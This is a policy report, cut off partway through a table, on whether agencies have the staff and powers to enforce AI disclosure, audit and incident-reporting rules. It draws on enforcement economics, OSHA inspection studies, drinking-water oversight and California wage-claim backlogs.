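# Administrative capacity and the enforcement of AI rules

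## What it takes to enforce an AI rule

Laws in the United States and the European Union now require companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and organisations that use them, to disclose information, report incidents and submit to audits. Public agencies have to enforce these duties, and it is uncertain whether they can. The most common concern is that agencies lack administrative capacity, meaning the staff, money, expertise, information systems and procedures they can use to enforce a rule. Agencies can also fail because the law is too vague or gives them too few powers, and in that case a larger budget would change little.

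### One missing audit

Suppose a city requires every employer that screens job applicants with software to have an outside auditor test the software for bias once a year, and to post a summary of the results on its website. (New York City's Local Law 144 is similar.) A supermarket company posts nothing. A city official has to find out whether the company broke the law and, if it did, get the audit published. This takes five steps: knowing whom the rule covers, detecting a breach, proving it, penalising it and seeing it corrected. These steps make up the enforcement chain, and a failure at any of them can leave the duty unenforced.

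She cannot tell from the missing page alone whether the rule covers the company. The company may use no screening software, or only a program that sorts applications by date. To find out, she needs information that the company or its software vendor holds, and a legal power to demand it if they refuse. Governments find this step difficult even when they are looking at themselves. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a 2020 executive order told US federal agencies to list their own uses of AI, at best half of the agencies with demonstrable uses published a list. An earlier inventory had taken about thirty Stanford students more than a year.

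If the company does use such software, the missing summary is a breach, and spotting it took a few minutes. A summary that exists is harder to check. To know whether its figures are right, the official needs the applicant data, access to the software and someone able to analyse both. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that any such check needs information that is complete, up to date and verifiable when it comes from an untrusted source. Verifying it without direct access to what is being checked is still an open research problem. Marino and Lane argue for automated compliance software, and their view that human checkers cannot keep pace is a forecast. But the city official already has a similar difficulty, because an audit done in January may not describe the software in use later in the year.

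Staff hours mount up when a regulator has to prove a violation, because the company can dispute the facts, the definitions and the auditor's method. Officials may also disagree with each other. In one study that Guha and colleagues cite, health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation. Large cases also take years. The European Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and reached its first decision, a fine of €120 million, in December 2025. In between, the Commission sent further information requests, ordered X to preserve internal documents and sought access to the company's technical interfaces (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra 2026, *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*).

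Imposing a penalty requires legal authority, lawyers, usually a tribunal, and a decision to go ahead. Sponsors of US clinical trials must record their results in a federal database and can be fined thousands of dollars a day for delay. Guha and colleagues cite a 2020 report that found almost 55% of sampled trials violated the reporting requirements, while officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health had avoided punishing anyone.

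After the penalty, someone has to check whether the supermarket has complied. Job applicants are no better off if it pays the fine but posts no audit, or posts an audit of software it has since replaced.

### What the form of the rule changes

A disclosure rule requires a company to publish information or notify the people affected. The company pays to collect and publish the information, and anyone can check online whether a page is missing. An agency can write such a rule without knowing much about the technology, because it can demand whatever is "material", but it needs to know a good deal to tell whether the published information is true. US food regulators have abandoned random sampling of products, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food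 industry.

An incident reporting rule requires companies to tell an authority about specified harms or dangerous events within a deadline. This makes harm easier to detect, because the agency receives facts that only the company had. It does not make breaches of the reporting duty easier to detect, because an unreported incident leaves no visible gap in the agency's records. Guha and colleagues favour incident reporting for AI, partly because they think it takes little technical and institutional capacity to set up. That is plausible for receiving reports but much less so for discovering missing ones. Someone must also read the reports and work out which system each one concerns, a task that Guha and colleagues think a register of systems would make easier.

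An audit rule requires that someone other than the owner examine a system or company. The auditor takes over the most skilled part of detection from the agency, and the company usually pays for it. The agency must still know which companies needed an audit, and it must now judge the auditors too. Under all three kinds of rule, the agency still handles penalties and correction unless the law lets someone else bring a case.

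### Capacity and the binding constraint

Administrative capacity, as defined above, does not include legal powers. It helps to count the two separately because a legislature can grant a power with one sentence in a statute, while staff and expertise take money and time. The components of capacity also do not easily replace one another. Money is slow to produce expertise when fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go to work in government, according to figures Guha and colleagues cite. Agencies also build expertise through practice, which takes time. The FDA approved its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. A good register of who uses which software might save more staff hours than another inspector would add.

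Whether more capacity would help is a separate matter from whether an agency has little of it. Economists who study growth have a precise way of putting this. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, were writing about poor countries whose governments faced long lists of recommended reforms and could manage only a few. They model an economy with many distortions, such as taxes or market failures. The effect on welfare, *u*, of a small change in distortion *j*, whose size is τⱼ, is

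du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(sᵢ − pᵢ)/∂τⱼ

Here sᵢ and pᵢ are the values that society and private actors place on a little more of activity *i*. The multiplier λⱼ measures the direct gain from shrinking distortion *j* slightly, and it is zero when that constraint does not bind. The sum adds up the side effects on other distorted activities, which can increase the gain, reduce it or turn it into a loss. Since nobody can work out most of those side effects in advance, Hausmann and colleagues advise governments to reduce the distortion with the largest λ, which need not be the one that looks largest. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing heavily and yet gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if growth is held back because firms see little worth investing in.

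For enforcement, this report judges constraints by their effect on compliance instead of welfare. A limit binds if loosening it alone would raise compliance, and the binding constraint is the limit whose loosening would raise compliance most.

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 employers use hiring software. The city's law covers software that "substantially assists" a hiring decision, but this wording clearly applies to only 150 of the employers, and the city's lawyers will not pursue the rest. The city has five inspectors, who can each complete 40 checks a year.

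| Change | Employers clearly covered | Checks the staff could make | Checks made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 200 | 150 |
| Ten more inspectors | 150 | 600 | 150 |
| A clear definition covering all 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Both | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |

Hiring ten more inspectors adds no checks here, because the current ones have already run out of employers they can check. A clear definition adds only 50 checks before staff becomes the limit, but hiring the same ten inspectors then adds 400 more. So loosening the binding constraint can make another one bind. These interactions matter more in enforcement than the advice to loosen the constraint with the largest λ might suggest, because the steps of the chain depend on each other. If the city had started with 200 clearly covered employers, neither change alone would have added any checks, and testing one limit at a time would have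 missed both. The number of checks is also only a proxy for compliance. If the city couldn't impose fines, employers might ignore the letters that follow all 600 checks.

### Four rivals to the capacity explanation

Unclear scope is the limit on enforcement in the invented city, where nobody can say with confidence what the rule covers. This problem is common in practice. US Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI in the federal inventory, and added it after academics pointed out the omission. In New York, city officials feared that regulation of automated decision systems "would apply to every calculator and Excel document".

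An agency may also fail to enforce a rule because it lacks legal powers rather than administrative capacity. It may be unable to enter premises, demand documents or impose a fine, and extra inspectors cannot examine what the law allows a company to withhold.

Sometimes the problem is a lack of information or reliable measurement. Researchers define fairness in several ways, some of which are incompatible, so two competent auditors can disagree about the same hiring software. Agreeing on how to measure things is slow. US agencies began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and had a standard for fingerprint ridges in 1986, but visa posts and airports did not begin taking all ten prints everywhere until 2008.

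Finally, a lack of political will means the people in charge choose not to enforce the rule. The clinical-trial database looks like an example, though an agency with too few lawyers would also fail to issue fines.

These explanations predict different things. If capacity is the constraint, there should be a backlog of known breaches that nobody has had time to pursue, and agencies with more staff should enforce the same law more. If the law's scope is unclear, there should be disputes over definitions and companies that never come forward. If agencies lack powers, cases should stall when a company refuses to cooperate. If measurement is weak, checks should end without a clear answer, and if will is weak, agencies should fail to act on solid cases. In practice the signs overlap, and a lack of money is especially hard to rule out. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding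 Constraint to Growth*, report from more than a decade of growth diagnostics that a finance constraint is often hard to disprove. The same caution applies to agencies, since almost all of them could use a bigger budget.

A failed inventory in California fits several of the explanations. A 2023 law told the state's technology department to list all high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. The department emailed the agencies twice and reported that there were none. *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, responds with a list of publicly known systems, including an algorithm that scores unemployment claims for likely fraud. Siegel Singh blames a shortage of technical talent in state government. That may be right, since two emails are a poor procedure and a better one would have taken people who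 knew what to look for. But a well-staffed department could have given the same answer if nobody wanted a long list, or if agencies read "high-risk" narrowly. Some of the listed systems, such as a chatbot for student-aid applicants, may well fall outside the term.

### Technical and institutional limits

Guha and colleagues argue that capacity is only part of the problem. They examine disclosure, auditing, registration (telling the government which systems exist) and licensing (obtaining its permission before building or releasing one). They call a proposal technically feasible if agreed methods exist for doing what it requires, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch can develop the rule and carry it out. They find that all four proposals fall short on both measures.

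Disclosure rules may demand things developers cannot supply, such as a forecast of a system's future impacts or an explanation of a prediction that experts would accept. Registration needs a threshold, which could be based on model size or training computation. Both are easy to measure, but smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, so the regulator would have to keep revising the threshold. Companies also design around thresholds, as the chipmaker Nvidia did when it produced a slower chip to stay under a US export limit. The number of models is also a concern, since Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already hosted more than 120,000 when Guha and colleagues were writing.

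Licensing adds the problem of testing a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of tasks, before anyone knows what people will use it for. The regulator must then decide which updates are large enough to need a new licence. Audits lack standards, and no agency is equipped to do them at scale. Private auditors could do them, but auditors that a company chooses and pays have a reason to please it.

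The argument's facts about AI models date from 2023 and 2024, and much of it rests on analogies with drugs, food and accounting. It sets political feasibility aside, so it offers little evidence about political will. Its main limit is that it shows several constraints exist together but not which one is the binding constraint. Guha and colleagues come close to identifying one for government-run audits. They expect the shortage of technical talent to be an insurmountable barrier in the near term, which favours the capacity explanation.

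### Comparing capacity across countries

Comparing countries that have similar laws but different agencies could show how much capacity matters, but the data for this barely exist. The closest study is in a neighbouring field. Abbas and colleagues coded 409 laws and policies on online misinformation and scored the breadth of the formal powers they contain. The score has almost no correlation with the World Bank's rating of a country's government effectiveness (about −0.03) and a weak negative correlation with the rule of law (about −0.26). Broad formal powers are therefore a poor guide to whether a government can use them. This is not a direct test of enforcement, since the World Bank's measure covers government in general and does not count cases.

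South Korean police figures in the same work are more suggestive. Over three years, 793 reported deepfake sex offences led to about 16 arrests. In the first nine months of 2024, there were 812 reports and police apprehended 387 suspects. Parliament widened the offence only that September, so new powers cannot explain much of the rise in enforcement. Public attention also grew during this period and police set up a dedicated task force, so it is hard to separate the effect of capacity from that of political will.

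Separating them would require figures on each agency's staff, budget, expertise and caseload. Abbas and colleagues do not have these figures and propose a capacity indicator for their 2027 update. On AI policy specifically, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the EU, including whether the responsible institutions can implement their commitments. It mentions skilled staff, reliable data, infrastructure, funding that lasts beyond the first announcement, and coordination between regulators. But Prabhakar, R S and colleagues score official documents, and they state that they do not estimate enforcement success. A document can show that a government promised its regulator staff, but not whether anyone was hired. A single score for the whole EU could also hide large differences between member states, because national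 authorities share enforcement of the EU AI Act with the Commission's AI Office.

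## How staff numbers and penalties determine compliance

Ten investigators may be a large staff or a small one, depending on how many companies they oversee and what those companies stand to lose by breaking the rule. The usual starting point for working this out is the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, from *Crime and punishment* (1968). In this model, a government chooses how much to spend on police and courts, which helps determine the probability of catching and convicting an offender. It also chooses the size and form of the punishment.

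### The expected penalty

In the simplest version for companies, a company complies if

p × F ≥ c

Here p is the probability that a company in breach has to pay a penalty in a given year, F is the size of the penalty, and c is what the company would spend to comply that year. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. The company in this model cares only about money, knows p, and regards a 1% chance of losing $1 million as no worse than losing $10,000 for certain.

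Suppose a law on hiring software covers 20,000 employers, and the agency has 10 investigators who each close 25 cases a year. If they choose employers at random, they reach 250 a year, so each employer has a 1.25% chance of being investigated. If complying costs an employer $20,000 a year, the penalty has to be more than $20,000 / 0.0125, or $1.6 million, for complying to be cheaper. Doubling the staff would halve that figure to $800,000. These figures assume that every investigation of an employer in breach ends in a penalty. If investigators could prove only half of the breaches, the necessary penalty would double, canceling the benefit of doubling the staff.

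Raising F looks much cheaper than hiring staff because a legislature can do it at no cost to the budget, but its deterrent effect is limited. Many small employers could not pay $1.6 million, and once a fine exceeds everything a company owns, increasing the fine deters it no further. Officials and judges may also refuse to impose such a large fine for a missing web page, in which case p falls as F rises. Private lawsuits can add to what a company stands to lose without using agency staff.

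Suppose instead that a law covers only the ten developers of the most capable AI models, and that the specialised office enforcing it also has ten investigators. The office can examine every developer every year. If an examination uncovers and proves an existing breach half the time, p is 50%, and the penalty needs to be only twice the cost of complying, compared with 80 times for the employers. A duty that costs a developer $5 million a year would need a penalty of $10 million. More investigators would help only if they made the examinations better, so p depends mostly on the office's expertise and its access to the developer's records.

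### Swamping

Random selection ignores complaints, which can lead an agency straight to violators. If every breach produces a complaint, investigators need not spend time on companies that comply, and the probability of a penalty becomes

p = K / V

where K is the number of cases the agency can handle in a year and V is the number of violators. (If there are fewer violators than cases, p is 1.) A company's risk now depends on what other companies do. The table uses the same 250 cases and $20,000 compliance cost, with a penalty of $200,000.

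| Violators | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100% | $200,000 | Comply |
| 1,000 | 25% | $50,000 | Comply |
| 2,500 | 10% | $20,000 | Either |
| 5,000 | 5% | $10,000 | Violate |
| 20,000 | 1.25% | $2,500 | Violate |

The tipping point is K × F / c, or 2,500 violators. Below it, each violator would save money by complying, so the number of violators falls and the remaining ones face a growing risk of being fined, until all companies comply. Above it, more companies break the law and the risk for each falls further, until all 20,000 are in violation and the agency fines 250 of them a year. Either outcome can last indefinitely under the same law, staffing and fines.

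*When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a report on crime control for the US Justice Department, describes how common offences can "swamp" enforcement in this way. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) reaches a similar result with a formal model, in which more than one stable level of offending arises naturally when an authority has to choose its enforcement resources in advance and cannot increase them later. Real companies have different compliance costs, so the tipping would be less abrupt than in the table.

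Swamping also changes the effect of hiring. If all 20,000 employers are violating the law, going from 10 investigators to 40 produces more fines but no more compliance, because the tipping point rises only to 10,000 violators. An evaluator could easily conclude that staffing was never the problem. With slightly more than 80 investigators, complying would be cheaper even for an employer that expected everyone else to violate. Once employers were complying, the agency could in principle return to 10 investigators, who could handle the few remaining violations.

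None of this works if the agency cannot recognise violators. Under random inspection, a violator's chance of being penalised, p, is 1.25% whether 20,000 employers are in breach or only one. The first employer to stop complying therefore faces an expected penalty of $2,500 instead of $200,000, and mass compliance breaks down. Hiring software is likely to have this problem, because rejected applicants often do not know that a program was involved. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a missing disclosure is a breach, a problem known as null compliance.

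If the agency learns of only 5% of breaches, hiring more staff to handle complaints can't make compliance worthwhile. No violator's risk of being penalized can exceed 5%, so the expected penalty can't exceed $10,000. At the penalty and compliance cost assumed here, the agency has to learn of at least 10% of breaches before full compliance can sustain itself.

### Two ways to concentrate enforcement

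An agency that cannot hire more staff can still choose whom to threaten with penalties, for example by treating past offenders more strictly. The economist Winston Harrington modelled this approach in 1988 to explain a puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). As *Regulatory dealing* summarises it, firms complied much of the time even though the EPA rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty when it did was small compared with the cost of compliance.

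*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes Harrington's model, in which firms move between two groups depending on their compliance record. The groups differ in the chance of inspection and the severity of the fine.

Suppose the agency in the employer example keeps a list of 2,000 past offenders and spends half of its 250 inspections on them. A listed employer then has a 6.25% chance of inspection each year, and any other employer about 0.7%. An unlisted employer caught in breach is only added to the list, while a listed one pays $200,000. The expected penalty for a listed employer in breach is therefore $12,500 a year, which is less than the $20,000 cost of complying. But a listed employer that passes an inspection leaves the list and can then ignore the law at little risk. An employer that complies only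 while listed spends about a tenth of its time on the list, so it pays about $2,000 a year on average, while one that never complies stays on the list and pays an average of $12,500 a year. Listed employers therefore comply if they care enough about the future, whereas no employer would comply under the same fine with uniform inspection.

The gain is limited, since 18,000 employers still violate the law at any given time. A listed employer would wait an average of 16 years for the inspection that clears it, and few managers plan that far ahead. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs. When Cason and Gangadharan tested the model in a laboratory, participants changed their behaviour less sharply than it predicts.

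Evidence from actual regulation is more encouraging. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied air pollution enforcement, where the EPA designates some repeat offenders as high-priority violators and exposes them to high fines. They estimate that ending this special treatment would raise pollution damages by 164% if fines stayed constant, and that fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damages constant. These figures come from simulations using an estimated model of plants' decisions. The EPA had years of records on past violations, but a new AI agency would start with none, so it could not use this method in its first years.

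The other method is to announce an order of priority. Kleiman illustrated it in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob can each comply for $10 or risk a $15 penalty, and the authority can punish only one of them per round. If both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. If the authority announces that it will punish Al first, Al complies to avoid a certain $15 penalty. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to pay, so he complies too, and the authority punishes nobody.

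In practice, an agency overseeing 20,000 employers could announce that this year it will pursue only one group of 2,000, such as hospitals and care homes. Even if all of them violate the rules, each faces a 12.5% chance of a $200,000 penalty, so the expected penalty is $25,000 and complying is cheaper. Once they comply, the agency can use nearly all of its 250 cases on the next group, and after ten rounds it has covered everyone. This again requires complaints or some other way of spotting violators. An agency that could only inspect at random would have to keep inspecting the first 2,000 forever, because they would have no penalty to fear once the investigators moved on.

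Announcing the priorities matters as much as having them because, as Kleiman writes, "an unperceived threat has no deterrent power". His supporting cases involve people on probation and local drug markets, and companies with lawyers may respond differently. An AI agency would also have to defend leaving most sectors alone for several years.

### Why firms comply more than the model predicts

Harrington's answer to the puzzle still assumes that firms care only about money. *Regulatory dealing* makes the same assumption and proposes that the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. But money may not be the whole explanation. The survey *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* concludes that inspections and sanctions do deter pollution, but that deterrence cannot account for all the behaviour researchers observe.

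Some managers want to obey the law or keep good relations with the regulator. *Certainty of Punishment* cites research in which small monetary incentives crowded out such motives, and explicit threats and coercive enforcement styles reduced compliance. Companies may also misjudge p, or worry about losing customers and staff. c can be lower than it looks if a software vendor pays for one audit and shares it with all its clients, because each employer may then spend very little.

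Responsive regulation, a theory that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed in the early 1990s, is designed to use companies' willingness to comply without depending on it. The regulator begins with advice and persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the company resists, and keeps severe sanctions, such as withdrawing a licence, for the worst cases. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. If advice and persuasion settle most cases, the agency can save its lawyers for the few that remain, and it avoids antagonising companies that would have complied anyway.

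Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* uses evolutionary game theory to identify when a mixture of cooperation and deterrence succeeds. The regulator's strategy must be "at once vengeful and forgiving", suitable sanctions must exist, and firms must care enough about future encounters to give up the short-term gain from evasion. Ten developers that deal with the same office every year could meet the last condition. An employer with a 1.25% annual chance of inspection meets an investigator once in 80 years on average, so it has little reason to build goodwill.

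Regulators also need to back up persuasion with actual fines. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine for pollution increased compliance far more than an additional inspection did, and detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions. A small AI agency that sent only warning letters could therefore follow the lower steps of responsive regulation without increasing compliance.

### Evidence from workplace safety inspections

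Some of the best evidence on these ideas comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Like the agency in the employer example, OSHA can visit few of the workplaces it regulates. It and its state partners inspect less than 1% of about 8 million a year.

California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and injury costs fell by 26%. The study found no sign of harm to employment, sales or firm survival. It used workers' compensation claims because inspections can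 make employers keep fuller injury logs, which would look like an increase in injuries. The study is not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not know which workplaces had been eligible for random selection but not chosen, and had to find similar ones for comparison. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate.

In a larger federal programme, OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates, and when a local office could not visit its whole list, software randomly selected which ones to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared 6,977 cases in which a workplace on the list was assigned an inspection with 9,164 in which it was not. They estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. An inspection cost OSHA about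 $3,400, and they put the social benefit at roughly 35 times the cost.

The 9% figure needs some caution. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* that the researchers' pre-specified analysis found a 3% reduction at workplaces chosen for inspection, with a p-value of 0.07. The foundation calls this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces received an inspection within four years, and OSHA later inspected 24% of the others, which reduces the measured difference between the two groups. The 9% figure estimates the effect of an inspection itself, so it should be larger, but it relies on more assumptions.

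Even at the higher figure, a small AI team's inspections would directly prevent little harm. If they worked as well as OSHA's and harm were spread evenly, visiting 250 of 20,000 employers would reduce total harm by about 0.1%. Visiting different employers each year would bring the reduction to about 0.6% after five years. Individual inspections can be well worth their cost and still barely reduce total harm, unless they also influence companies that nobody visits.

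The federal lottery suggests that a higher chance of inspection does not automatically change behaviour. Workplaces with injury rates just above the cutoff for OSHA's list were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among workplaces that OSHA did not inspect, however, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries above and below the cutoff. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so the result fits Kleiman's point that people don't respond to threats they don't perceive.

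### Publicity

Press releases had a much larger effect on uninspected workplaces. In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A release from earlier that year described missing guardrails and improper wiring at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

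*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares facilities with penalties just above and just below the cutoff for a press release. These facilities should be much alike, so a later difference between their neighbours is probably due to the publicity. After a press release, other facilities in the same industry within 5 kilometres had 73% fewer violations. The reduction was about 36% within 10 kilometres and 30% within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as a single press release. A 2017 draft of the paper put the number at "at least 40", so the exact equivalence is uncertain, but even 40 would be a large number for one press release to match.

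This approach may not work where unions are weak. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that facilities improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who can use bad publicity to make demands.

An AI enforcement team should publish its findings, since it has already paid for the investigation and publicity adds little to the cost. But it can't assume it will get the same results as OSHA. Rejected job applicants don't know each other and have no union to bargain with the employer. Publicity may work better on software vendors, whose clients can switch to a competitor, or on large AI developers, whose staff and customers follow the news. Nobody has tested this with a comparable study design. The team would also need to win some serious cases first,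 because OSHA's press releases described violations that inspectors had documented and penalised.

### Better targeting

Choosing inspections more carefully can also stretch a small staff. OSHA's programme selected workplaces mainly by their injury rate two years earlier. Johnson, Levine and Toffel used the randomised inspections to estimate how many injuries OSHA would have prevented with the same number of visits under other rules. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) sets out the results:

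| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Injury rate two years earlier (actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Average injuries over four years | 1.9 |
| Machine-learning prediction of future injuries | 2.1 |
| Machine-learning prediction of the benefit from inspection | 2.2 |

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that better rules for choosing which workplaces OSHA inspects could have prevented up to 16,000 injuries over the decade studied. Most of the gain comes from averaging four years of injury data, which requires only a spreadsheet. Injuries fluctuate a lot from year to year, so a list based on a single year includes workplaces that merely had bad luck. Machine learning adds a little more, but makes the selection rule harder to explain to the companies it picks. This additional gain held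 up when the researchers trained their models only on data that OSHA would have had at the time.

All of these rules depended on a compulsory survey that collected injury figures from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year. Employers reported the figures themselves and may have left some injuries out, but OSHA checked a random sample against their logs. An AI enforcement team usually has no similar data, so a register of software users and any complaints about them would probably help it more at first than a predictive model. If the register also recorded vendors, investigators could examine one widely used product and learn something about every employer that relies on it.

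Which cases an agency pursues also matters. Conversable Economist points out that the US tax authority audits many low-income people because their errors are easy to prove, although little money is at stake. An AI enforcement team that measured itself by cases won could similarly end up fining small employers for missing notices while ignoring flawed audits at large ones. It should also inspect some employers at random, partly so that no company can be sure of avoiding inspection. Random checks are the only direct way to measure how common breaches are among employers that nobody has complained about.

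## How local agencies carry out federal and state mandates

In the United States, one government often writes a rule and leaves another to enforce it. Congress provides for limits on contaminants in drinking water, and state agencies apply them. States adopt food safety codes, and county inspectors enforce them in restaurants. These duties are called mandates, as are duties placed on private companies. Local officials' actions can differ considerably from what the legislature wrote, and political scientists have tried to explain why since the 1970s.

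### Too many agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky, in *Implementation* (first published in 1973), studied a programme that almost everyone supported. In 1966 the federal Economic Development Administration set aside $23 million for public works in Oakland, California, expecting the projects to create about 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed Black residents. Three years later it had spent about $3 million, and few of the jobs existed. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed "the complexity of joint action". As O'Toole recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), many participants had to approve the plans, and their agreements then had to last.

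Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points, which together required 70 separate agreements. If each agreement has probability *q* and does not depend on the others, the chance of getting all *n* of them is

P = qⁿ

| Chance of each agreement | All 70 at the first attempt | All 70 with up to three attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 6 million | 57% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 93% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 99% |
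| 99% | 49% | Over 99.9% |

The middle column shows their argument. Even if every participant is 99% likely to agree each time, the programme has slightly less than an even chance of success. But this calculation assumes that every refusal is final. Officials can usually revise a plan and ask again, and with three attempts the chance of each agreement rises from q to 1 − (1 − q)³, which gives the right-hand column. They can also settle several approvals in one negotiation, and someone who has agreed once is more likely to agree again. A mandate with many participants is therefore more likely to run late than to fail.

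The same arithmetic applies to the enforcement chain. If each of its five steps works 80% of the time, the agency gets only 33% of breaches corrected. Second attempts help less here, because an agency can't try again to correct a breach it never noticed.

### Rationing by front-line staff

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) looks at the teachers, police officers and welfare workers who deal with the public. They have too many cases for the time available, their goals conflict, and their supervisors can't watch most of what they do. So they ration their effort by making people wait, asking for another form, choosing cases they can close quickly and using rules of thumb about who deserves attention. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy, whatever the statute requires.

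He also expected extra staff to help less than managers hope, because demand for a free service tends to grow when the service improves. An agency could hire many people and still have the same queue. Inspection is a little different because restaurants do not seek it out, but an inspector still decides how long to look and what to write down.

### Mandates without money

An unfunded mandate requires a government to do something without giving it the money. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of large federal mandates on states and local governments. It also lets members of Congress object to a bill that does not cover the cost, though a majority can overrule the objection. The act has a large exception for most duties that states accept as a condition of a federal grant. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States*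 (1997) that Congress cannot order state and local officials to run a federal programme, so federal agencies often offer states authority and part of the funding instead.

Local agencies usually receive only part of the money they need to carry out a federal or state mandate. They have to take staff from other work or leave some of the new work undone, and the easiest tasks to neglect are those that outsiders are least likely to notice.

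### Drinking water

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA has set limits or treatment rules for 89 contaminants, and every state except Wyoming has taken on enforcing them. When the Government Accountability Office examined this arrangement in *Drinking Water* (2011), there were more than 51,000 community water systems, over half of which served 500 people or fewer. Federal grants to the states totaled about $100 million a year, or less than $2,000 per community system, and could cover at most 75% of a state's costs. The states also had to oversee other water supplies, such as those of schools and campsites.

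Water systems test their own water and send the results to the state. State staff decide whether the results show a violation, notify the system if they do, and report violations to a federal database every three months. EPA auditors checked the database by using the systems' test results to work out which violations the states should have reported. GAO analysed these audits and estimated that the 14 states audited in 2009 had failed to report, or had misreported, 26% of health-based violations (95% confidence interval 12% to 40%). The estimate was 84%, or about 54,600 violations, for monitoring violations such as failing to test the water, sending results late or failing to warn the public promptly.

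In 91% of the errors on health-based violations, state staff had made the wrong decision about compliance, usually by never issuing a violation notice. The other 9% arose when data moved between state and federal databases. Unrecorded monitoring violations matter too, because a water system that doesn't test its water can't report contamination. GAO found that systems with monitoring violations were significantly more likely to have health-based ones. The gaps also affected the EPA's enforcement priorities, which it set by giving each water system points for its recorded violations.

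When GAO surveyed 41 federal and state water officials about the wrong decisions, 35 named training as a cause, 34 named staffing and 26 named funding. This is weak evidence alone, because officials have an interest in saying they need more resources. Nine also wanted EPA guidance to arrive before rules took effect, and one said that a state might overlook a violation out of "sympathy" for the water system. Still, trained staff time is most likely the main constraint at this step. The usual other explanations are weak because the states knew which systems the law covered, they had the power to act, and many of the rules were numerical limits.

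A lack of money at small water systems may limit how many violations get corrected. According to EPA figures for 2023, 40,982 water systems had reported violations. Regulators took informal action, such as sending a letter, at 27,149 of them and formal action at 2,398, or about 6%. Systems serving 3,300 people or fewer made up 93% of the enforcement priorities. Most water systems are small, so this does not show that small ones comply less. But a village system has few customers to pay for new treatment equipment. More state inspectors would not change that, and fines may leave the system with even less money for repairs.

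These newer figures come from the same kind of state reports that the auditors had found unreliable. The EPA stopped its audits in 2010 for lack of funds. GAO recommended resuming them, but the EPA replied in 2022 that its budget did not allow this, and the recommendation was still open in April 2026. Without the audits, nobody can tell whether states now report a larger share of violations than they did in 2009.

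### Wage claims in California

California gave its Labor Commissioner's Office a mandate with a firm deadline. A worker whose employer has underpaid them can file a claim without a lawyer, and the office has to issue a decision within 135 days. The California State Auditor's *The California Labor Commissioner’s Office* (2024) shows what happened to the unit that decides these claims:

| | 2017–18 | 2022–23 |
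|---|---|---|
| Authorised posts | 196 | 274.5 |
| Vacant posts | 12 | 91.5 |
| Filled posts | 184 | 183 |
| Decisions issued | About 5,800 | About 3,100 |
| Median days to a decision | 379 | 854 |
| Backlog at end of year | 22,000 | 47,000 |

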